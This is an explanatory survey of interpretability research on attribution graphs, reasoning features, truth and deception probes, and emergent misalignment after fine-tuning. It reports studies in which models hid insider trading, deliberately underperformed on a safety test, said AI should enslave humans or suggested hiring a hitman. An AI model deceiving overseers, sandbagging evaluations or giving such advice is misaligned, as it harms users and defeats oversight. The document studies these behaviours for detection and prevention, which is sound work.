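Ablating or steering one latent shows what that latent does. To explain an answer, a researcher also has to show how the active latents combined to produce it. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing these combinations as an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model took from one prompt to one output token. The graph shows measured links between latents but leaves out much of the computation.

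### How to build an attribution graph

The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in full, starts with the model's MLP layers. These process each token separately, and their neurons are hard to interpret. The team trains a cross-layer transcoder to imitate them. Each of its latents reads the activation at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The researchers then work through these steps:

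1. Run the prompt and record which latents are active at each token.
2. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real layer's output, add an error term to make up the difference, so that the totals match the original model exactly.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values for this prompt. Freeze the model's rescaling of activations too. The direct effects between latents are then linear.
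4. Calculate the effect of each node on every later node.
5. Remove the nodes and links that contribute little to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%.
6. Label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.
7. Change the groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The nodes are of four kinds: active latents, the tokens of the prompt, error terms and candidate output tokens. The link from a source *s* to a target *t* is:

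A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is how strongly the source is active, and *w* is how much one unit of the source adds to the target's input. Suppose a latent that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.5 from a Texas latent, 0.8 from a latent for naming capitals and −0.3 from an error term. Its total input is 2.0. If its threshold is 1, it fires, but without the Texas latent its input would be 0.5 and it would stay off. Nothing in the graph explains the −0.3, since error terms have no incoming links.

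### Links in the weights and links in use

Part of *w* comes directly from the transcoder's weights and is the same for every prompt. Researchers find this part, called the virtual weight, by measuring how well the directions that the source latent writes align with the direction that the target latent reads. The virtual weight shows how the source could affect the target if the source were active, while an attribution graph shows the effect it had on one prompt, including effects that travelled between tokens through attention.

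Virtual weights alone are a poor guide to a model's associations. With millions of latents writing into the same space, almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a latent for naming games, many of the connected latents had no clear relation to games. They got a more sensible list by multiplying each weight by a co-activation statistic:

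adjusted weight = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

V is the virtual weight, and the fraction is the source's average strength, weighted by the target's strength. If the two latents are never active together, the fraction is zero and the link disappears, however large V is.

But the correction can also give co-activation too much influence. A weight of 0.05 with a fraction of 8 gives 0.4, while a weight of 0.5 with a fraction of 0.2 gives only 0.1. The team found that many extremely small weights rose to the top, so the adjusted list partly repeats the co-activation table. The correction also misses inhibition. If one latent reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the correction removes the inhibitory link between them.

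### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

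The graph contained both a route from Dallas to "Austin" through Texas and a more direct one. In the first, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activated latents that promote names of capitals. The Texas and capital-name latents together activated latents that promote "Austin".

To test the graph, the team suppressed each group of latents by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened Texas and "Austin" but left the group for naming capitals almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming capitals made the model give words that were not capitals. When the team suppressed Texas and activated the latents for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

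The swap from Texas to California is the best evidence, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced Sacramento. It shows that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, but not whether the memorised link would have been enough on its own. Some replacements that weren't US states needed a much stronger intervention to change the answer, so the step from state to capital may be partly specific to US states.

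### What the links add to an explanation, and what they take away

A medical example shows why the links matter. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of the dangerous pregnancy complication preeclampsia. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but latents for both preeclampsia and gallbladder disease were active.

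A reader could tell from the labels alone that the model represented two diagnoses, but not which one led to the answer or why. The graph showed that the pregnancy latents contributed most to the preeclampsia latents, followed by the blood pressure latents, and that the preeclampsia latents then promoted latents for other symptoms of preeclampsia. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia latents, the model's answer changed to a question about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

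In other cases, the links make the model's apparent reasoning less convincing. Another prompt described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model responded with a question about chest pain, explaining that it could indicate a heart attack or similar emergency. Latents for such emergencies promoted the answer, but they received only weak input from the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses. It may have chosen chest pain largely because the symptom is associated with heart problems in general. A reader who saw only the written explanation, or only the latents' labels, would have had less reason to doubt the model's reasoning.

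### A familiar name and a false answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced an error to an association. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It replied that it could not confidently name a paper when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

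The explanation depends on a group of latents that promote declining to answer. They seem to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question, but latents for familiar people and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model could answer because of this suppression. When the prompt named an invented person, Michael Batkin, the latents that promote declining stayed active. Activating the latents for known answers could make the model name a sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

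Karpathy's name weakly activated some of the same latents, and those latents reduced the model's tendency to decline. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. Without the suppression, it started to answer, and it presumably then relied on a second association, between Karpathy and famous work on deep learning, to choose a plausible title.

The link between recognising a name and knowing facts about that person is usually reliable, because a model's training data generally contains more about people whose names it recognises. The link fails when a user asks for a particular fact that the model lacks. A monitor that took an active "known answer" latent to mean that the model had the answer would be wrong in the same cases.

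This account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the latents' normal activity, and activating the latents for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. An ordinary attribution graph could not have revealed the mechanism, because it shows only active latents and the important ones had been switched off. The team found these latents by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

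### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those describe only a small fraction of what the model did.

Ameisen and colleagues give several measurements of how much their transcoders fail to capture. When their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model replaced the MLP layers, without error terms, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with over 80% confidence. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. On one example prompt, only 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens, and the rest came from error terms. In the graph for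 an obfuscated malware request, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph did not show how the model recognised the request as harmful.

The method also does not explain how attention patterns form, because it freezes them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a latent that marked B as the right option. It did not explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, which happened through the attention patterns.

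Exact totals do not guarantee that the version of the model used for the graph has the same mechanism as the original either. The team changed activations in both and compared the results. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers. Influence scores between pairs of latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of real ablations. Short links are therefore more reliable than long chains, and the most important test is whether an intervention changes the original model's answer.

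Two later papers address some of these problems, though neither removes the error terms. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. This can show why the model attended to a particular token, but it also adds many more links to interpret. On a smaller scale, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* returns to the Dallas graph and compares how its latents respond to related prompts, which is a more systematic way to label and group them than reading examples by hand.

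### The search for reasoning features

Some researchers have looked for latents that represent reasoning itself. They usually compare a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary text, and pick the latents whose activations differ most. But step-by-step solutions contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider", so this method would also pick a latent that only detects these phrases.

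In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (first posted in January 2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It must stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning. And it must respond the same way when someone rewords a piece of reasoning without changing its logic.

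They also give a mathematical reason to expect cue detectors. Suppose reasoning text adds to the activation a fixed cue of strength *a* and a varied component of typical size *b*, spread evenly over *m* directions. A common sparsity penalty of strength λ shrinks each latent by λ/2 and sets it to zero if nothing is left. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue keeps a strength of 0.75. If *m* is 100, each part of the varied component is typically only 0.1, and their bound implies that less than 1.5% of the component's squared size survives. The calculation assumes the dictionary already contains all the right directions, so it explains how the failure could occur but not how often it does.

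For their main experiments, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of each latent's favourite words into ordinary text and measured the rise in activation in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Adding up their results over the 1,400 cases gives:

| Effect of inserting the words | Cases | Share |
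|---|---|---|
| Large (0.8 or more) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

Across all 22 combinations, the share of latents with at least a small effect ranged from 45% to 90%. A small effect is weak evidence against a latent being a genuine reasoning feature, because the team tried several ways of inserting the words and kept the strongest result. A latent that responded mainly to reasoning and slightly to "therefore" could show a small effect. Large effects are harder to reconcile with a genuine reasoning feature.

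The team then tested 248 of the 364 remaining cases using another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what each latent detected, along with two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that activated the latent to at least half its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of real reasoning that reduced the activation to below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 as false positives with high confidence. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

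All 248 latents failed, but the test was severe. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a search that long might find some even for a latent that is right 95% of the time. Running the same search on a latent with a well-established meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent, would show whether any latent can pass. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by this kind of comparison and accept that many latents together may represent reasoning.

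### Triggering reasoning by steering

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, seem at first to have found what Ma and colleagues could not. They told models to answer arithmetic word problems directly, without explanation, and steered one or a few latents while the model generated its first token. The models often began to reason step by step anyway. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

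| Model | Latents steered | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Prompted to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

Steering the latents has a large effect on behaviour in three families of models, but what the latents represent is harder to determine. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the most likely first token from a number or symbol to "Let", a common start to a worked solution. A model that has written "Let" tends to continue with the solution, and the intermediate steps can help it reach a better answer. A latent that promoted only this opening could therefore produce the whole gain in accuracy.

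To argue against such a reading, He and colleagues asked the model to restate each problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore", but without any calculation. This activated the latent even less than asking for a direct answer did, so the latent doesn't simply respond to those words. However, it is most active at the start of an answer, and it could represent an intention to begin a worked solution without representing any of the reasoning that follows.

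The second argument is that suppressing 25 of these latents in Qwen3 4B lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1% when it was prompted to reason. But the model scored 34.5% when it answered directly, so accuracy should have fallen only to about that level if suppression had just switched off reasoning. The further drop suggests that the intervention also damaged something else. Suppressing 25 unrelated latents to the same degree would help show the extent of that damage.

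He et al. also found that the latent in Llama 3.1 8B did not predict whether an answer was correct. They interpret the latent as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode. In normal use, though, its activity correlated only weakly (0.14) with whether the prompt asked for reasoning. Forcing the latent on triggers reasoning, but that doesn't establish that an ordinary prompt triggers reasoning in the same way.

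Steering helped little or not at all on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. He et al. suggest this is because the questions depend less on multi-step reasoning. A limit on answer length is another likely cause, since several models' answers averaged about 510 tokens, with very little variation, when the models were prompted to reason. Another model, which could write longer answers (more than 3,500 tokens on average), scored 42.9% on GPQA with reasoning and 34.3% without.

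The two studies are therefore compatible. Ma and colleagues tested what a latent responds to, while He and colleagues tested what happens when it is forced on. A latent can fail the first test and pass the second because activating it could trigger reasoning that the latent doesn't itself carry out. The studies also used different layers and dictionaries for the Gemma models they had in common. A direct comparison would use the word insertions and paraphrases to test the latents that He and colleagues steered. It would also force the first token to be "Let" without any steering. If this raised accuracy as much as steering did, the latent's effect on the first token would be enough to explain the steering result.

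### What a truth probe may be reading

Researchers face a similar problem when they look for a model's beliefs. They train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, hoping to find the model's own judgement of truth. But several other properties usually correlate with truth, so the probe may be detecting one of those instead.

- **What people commonly say.** True statements are repeated more often than most false ones. A probe for familiar claims would do well until it met a popular myth.
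- **What a character holds.** A model has to keep track of what a narrator or speaker accepts in order to continue the text. In most factual writing, the speaker's view and the truth are the same.
- **What sounds approving.** "Correct" and "good" occur in similar contexts, and the value entanglement described in the previous section shows that some models mix up different kinds of positive judgement.

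Suppose 950 of 1,000 test statements are both true and commonly said, or neither. A probe that detects only whether a statement is commonly said will score 95% at telling true statements from false ones, but it will get the other 50 all wrong. The overall score doesn't show this, so a fair test needs many statements that are true but rarely said, or false but commonly said.

Contrast-consistent search was an early attempt to find truth without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They trained a probe to assign probabilities p₊ and p₋ to the two versions by minimising:

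loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from meeting this requirement by always outputting 0.5. The resulting probes often predicted correct answers better than the models' own outputs did.

The loss has no term for truth, however, and any property that holds for exactly one of the two versions can reduce it to zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. When they added a character Alice's opinion of whether each film review was positive, the probe often learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained on labelled statements could also fail on simple negations of them. Logical consistency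 alone is therefore not enough to identify truth, though these results do not rule out that models represent it.

### Probes for deception

More recent work has focused on the narrower and more practical question of whether a model is being deceptive. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested the probes on more realistic cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

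Those are good results, since the test cases differed from the training examples. But ordinary conversations rarely mention fraud or concealment, so we can't tell from the 1% figure how often the probe would flag honest discussions of insider trading. Even 1% may be too high in practice. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, the probe would flag about ten honest replies for every deceptive one it caught. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged that it did not perform well enough to be a robust defence.

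*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito et al., 2025) makes it harder for lie-detection methods to rely on correlated clues. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, and varies both the reason for lying and the subject of the lie. The methods tested, which included probes, systematically missed some kinds of lie. They did worst when nobody could tell from the conversation alone that the model had lied. Probes would be most valuable in these cases, because a reader could catch many of the other lies from the text.

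Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that to label a false answer as deceptive, a researcher has to know that the model represents the truth and is trying to mislead. A model that is mistaken, or that is following an instruction to play a liar, may give the same answer. A larger dataset of the same kind can't solve this problem, so evaluating a detector of beliefs requires an independent way to establish what the model believes.

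### Do such representations amount to beliefs?

The argument for calling a model's representations beliefs is that some of them do much of what beliefs do. In the Dallas example, the model used an accurate link between Dallas and Texas to answer, and changing the intermediate step changed the answer as expected. This result fits well with Beckmann and Queloz's account, in which a model's knowledge of a fact lies in a link between two concepts. On this view, it doesn't matter that the model learned from text, because people also learn most facts about distant places from what others write.

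Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues for much more caution. A language model by itself computes which words are likely to follow others. Belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood by checking claims against the world, and predicting text doesn't provide that ability. It is also unclear who would hold the belief. If a model writes dialogue for a character who thinks the Earth is flat, its activations have to represent that opinion, but nobody would attribute it to the model. The ordinary assistant may also be a character, so researchers can't assume that the underlying network shares its opinions.

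*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) turns part of the dispute into tests of whether a representation is accurate, whether it is coherent with related ones, whether it works the same way across subjects, and whether the model uses it. The Dallas link passes the tests of accuracy and use for one question. To test coherence, a researcher could make the model treat Dallas as a Californian city, then ask about the city's time zone and its state's governor and neighbors. If only the model's answer about the state capital changed, the link might serve just one kind of question, and calling it a belief would be an overstatement.

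These tests can show how far a model's behaviour on one question predicts its behaviour on others. They can't settle whether belief requires contact with the world, which is partly a question about what "belief" means, but that is less useful to someone monitoring a model. A single direction that separates true statements from false ones is little help in predicting the model's behaviour across questions unless the model uses that direction consistently.

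### What a model can report

Even if a model has something like beliefs, it may be unable to report many of the influences on its answers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied the boundary between what a model can and can't report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is used to look for concepts that an activation is "poised to verbalize", a phrase from *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog post about the work.

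A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output would change after a small change in each input. The J-lens averages an activation's effects on the model's eventual outputs over many contexts, so it can detect a concept that the model is ready to output later, even if the next word is unrelated. But averaging can hide an effect that is present in every context. If a pattern made a word more likely in half of the contexts and equally less likely in the rest, its average effect would be zero.

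Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations found this way the J-space. They compare it to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likewise compares the J-space to thoughts that people can describe and control. On this account, most of a language model's computation happens outside the J-space and does not appear in the model's reports.

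In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, place the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Their commentary is a useful outside assessment, but it was not fully independent of the original work, because they exchanged questions and results with one of its authors while the paper was still changing. *J-Space*, an article that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the finding neither demonstrates nor rules out subjective experience. Researchers can study whether a model can report a representation, which is a question about function, without settling whether the model has subjective experience.

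The J-lens gives limited evidence about a model's beliefs, because a model can be ready to mention a concept without accepting any claim about it. For example, a model that is about to deny that Paris is in Italy has to be ready to mention Italy. The lens also gives a set of concepts without the links between them, so finding "Texas" and "capital" together would not establish that the model combined them to reach "Austin". A researcher would still need a graph or an intervention to show that.

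A model may not report the method it uses to do arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Ameisen and colleagues found several paths running in parallel. Some roughly estimated the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, but the tens digit stayed correct. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, and the attribution graph showed no sign that it had used that method.

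## How fine-tuning spreads along learned associations

Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold a model's associations, so training the model to do one thing can change how it behaves on other things it connects with the first. The best-known example involves training on computer code.

### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for coding help, and the assistant replied with code that contained a security vulnerability, without comment or explanation. For example, a user asked for a function to copy a file, and the assistant wrote one that also let everyone on the computer change the copy. The users' requests never mentioned security.

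After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. To see whether anything else had changed, the team asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had the original GPT-4o score how harmful each answer was. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of their husband consider hiring a hitman.

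The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, the newest model in the experiment, but stayed under 10% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It was lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini than for GPT-4o.

The team also trained models on three comparison datasets. Training on secure code did not cause similar broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests.

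The third dataset contained the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for example for educational purposes. Models fine-tuned on it did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent and not only on what it writes.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the request also changes how much the model has to learn. When a user asks for a vulnerability, an ordinary model is already likely to write one, so the examples may change its weights less. They also don't train it to write insecure code unasked. A stricter test would be to continue the educational training until the weights had changed as much as in the main experiment, then ask the eight questions again.

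Later experiments ruled out some simpler explanations, including that the effect depends on the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which hadn't had that training, also became misaligned. It answered every question with code, so the team had to embed the questions in a programming task. Some harmful answers were then hard to distinguish from insecure code, so the exact rates are uncertain.

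Misalignment increased when the team asked for answers as Python strings or in JSON, a data format. Even models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers when asked for Python strings. A test that uses only ordinary questions can therefore miss the problem.

Stopping training early doesn't look like a solution. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code began to show more signs of misalignment than versions trained on secure code after about 40 training steps, while the models were still getting better at the coding task.

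### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers to one subject at a time. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. A model trained on incorrect answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

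They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Rewarding incorrect answers made o3-mini, a reasoning model, misaligned too. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training had strengthened something the model already represented. They looked for it by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, which they call model diffing:

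1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions, and calculate how much each latent's average activation changed.
3. Take the 1,000 latents that increased most, and steer the original model with each one.
4. Keep the ten that most strongly control misalignment, limiting the steering so that no more than 10% of answers become incoherent.
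5. Read the texts that activate these ten latents most strongly.

The latent with the largest effect responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. It also responded to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. Most of the other nine responded to sarcasm or fiction, including one that responded to long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

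One explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from its training text. Fine-tuning that rewards bad answers can make them more likely by strengthening a character who would give them. That character's other traits then appear when the user asks about something else. After reinforcement learning, o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned characters like this, including a "bad boy persona".

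The causal evidence is fairly good. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona latent made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced their misalignment. The team chose the ten latents for their large effects, so the measured effects are probably somewhat inflated. But the latents worked across several fine-tuned models, which would be unlikely if their large effects were due only to chance.

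However, the toxic persona can explain only part of the misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), steering away from it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Steering towards it made the model recommend breaking the law more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering towards the latent for sarcasm and satire could produce them. No single latent produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any of the fine-tuned models. Each dataset seems to strengthen a different mixture of characters and tones.

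### Detecting the change early and reversing it

In the main comparison, the average increase in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The test was not fully independent, because the team had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents.

Some models were trained on a mix of correct and incorrect data. When only 5% of the examples were incorrect, the latent was already clearly more active, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were incorrect. A developer who looked only at the answers could have concluded that a slightly contaminated dataset was harmless.

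The latent's activation also increased in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. This model scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on other tests.

In these experiments, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, so they repeated the first part of the search using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that increased most, out of 2.1 million. Someone reading through those 100 might have noticed them, but would still have needed a test for the misbehaviour to find out which ones affected behaviour.

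Reversing the misalignment took very little data. OpenAI reports that 30 training steps on secure code, using 120 examples, reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0%. Wang and colleagues' paper gives 35 steps and a final score of 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. After 35 steps on correct health advice, the score was 0.5%.

The model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. So a model can behave well in conversation again while keeping much of the insecure coding habit that caused the problem. On a wider set of tests, some other misbehaviour also remained above its original level after 180 steps.

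It is less clear how often emergent misalignment happens with natural data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 real vulnerable functions written by people, and the toxic persona latent barely changed. Some models trained on human-written data gave misaligned answers, but they also gave incoherent ones. Misalignment was below 1% in models that stayed coherent. One possible reason is that most vulnerabilities in real code are honest mistakes, which don't suggest a malicious author. Another is that the synthetic answers were more uniform.

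### Overlap between feature directions

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that misalignment spreads because feature directions overlap. Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation *h* along the direction for insecure code:

Δh ≈ α d_insecure

Here α is the size of the push. The change in the reading of another feature *j* is the part of this movement that lies along its own direction:

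Δfⱼ = ⟨dⱼ, Δh⟩ ≈ α⟨dⱼ, d_insecure⟩

If both directions have length 1, the last term is their cosine similarity multiplied by α. So if an insecure-code feature and a toxic feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a push of 2 along the first raises the reading of the second by 0.6. Minegishi and colleagues call this gradient spillover. It can happen even if no training example contains toxic content and the toxic feature doesn't help with the coding task.

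This derivation concerns one activation, but the model also misbehaves on prompts without any code. A single linear layer can show how the push might reach them. Suppose the layer computes h = Wx, and a training step with learning rate η pushes *h* along *d*. The change in the weights is ΔW = η d xᵀ, so on a new prompt with input *x′* the output moves by:

Δh′ = η (x · x′) d

The push on the new prompt therefore depends on how similar its input is to the training input. If *x · x′* is a quarter of *x · x*, a push of 2 on the coding prompt becomes 0.5 on the new one, and the spillover falls from 0.6 to 0.15. A real model has many layers, but the calculation fits Betley and colleagues' finding that questions in a code-like format produced more misalignment.

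To measure the overlap, Minegishi and colleagues used public sparse autoencoders for five open models. They found the 100 latents whose activity best distinguished insecure from secure code, and the 100 that best distinguished toxic from non-toxic text. They then averaged the highest cosine similarities between the two groups. In Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.209 for insecure code and toxic features, compared with 0.047 for secure code and toxic features. Bad advice gave similar averages of 0.254 for health, 0.270 for careers and 0.280 for law.

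A few latents that appear in both groups might account for much of this gap, because each has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code latents were also in the toxic group, and the other 83 averaged 0.047, the overall average would be 0.209. The result would then reflect features that the two concepts share, and spillover between separate features would not be needed to explain it. Counting the shared latents and repeating the comparison without them would show whether this is the case.

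Another concern is that some of the latents could represent the negative verdict the model was about to give. The team showed the model each piece of code, asked it to classify the code as insecure or secure, and read the latents at the last token before its answer. Cho and colleagues found that models can mix up different kinds of "bad", such as immorality and bad grammar. Automated descriptions of some insecure-code latents mention file paths and user permissions, so the verdict can't explain all of them. The team could check the rest by reading the latents while the model processes the code, without asking it for a verdict.

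### Checking overlap against the number of misaligned answers

If overlap causes the misalignment, models with more overlap should generally become more misaligned. The table gives the average similarities and the number of misaligned answers after each kind of training. None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

| Model | Similarity, insecure code and toxic | Similarity, secure code and toxic | Misaligned answers, insecure code | Misaligned answers, secure code |
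|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | .209 | .047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .173 | .044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | .139 | .051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .303 | .045 | 35 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .168 | .076 | 81 | 11 |

Minegishi and colleagues point out that within the Gemma family, misalignment falls as similarity falls. But Llama 3.1 8B has by far the highest similarity and gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the other four models. Across all five models, the correlation between similarity and the number of misaligned answers after insecure code is only about 0.03. Five models are too few to rule out a relationship, but these figures don't support one across model families.

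One possible defence is that the models' autoencoders differ in width and design, which can change the measured similarities. But Llama's autoencoder doesn't seem to inflate every comparison, because its similarity for secure code is about the same as Gemma's. Models may also differ in how strongly fine-tuning pushes the insecure-code features. The formula includes this strength as α, alongside the cosine, but the comparison between models leaves it out.

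The secure-code results are a bigger problem. Training on secure code produced 56 misaligned answers in Gemma 2 2B, even though the secure-code features had a similarity of only .047 with the toxic ones. That is more than Llama gave after training on insecure code. If we subtract the secure-code answers as a baseline, insecure code added 41 misaligned answers in Gemma 2 2B and 47 in the 9B model, so the order within the Gemma family changes too.

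The results for bad advice also don't follow the trend with model size. After training on incorrect health advice, Gemma 2 2B gave 297 misaligned answers, the 9B model 546 and the 27B model 22. The 9B model also gave the most misaligned answers after training on bad career and legal advice. Something other than overlap must be affecting the totals. Some of the smallest model's misaligned answers could reflect general damage from fine-tuning, since the scoring excluded only answers that scored below 50 out of 100 for coherence.

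### Filtering the training data by direction

Minegishi and colleagues also used overlap to choose which data to remove. They mixed secure and insecure examples, measured how closely each example's activation aligned with the toxic features, and removed the closest half. After training on the rest, Gemma 2 2B gave 57 misaligned answers instead of 87. Removing a random half left 84. In Gemma 2 9B, the same method cut the number from 62 to 27, compared with 53 for random removal.

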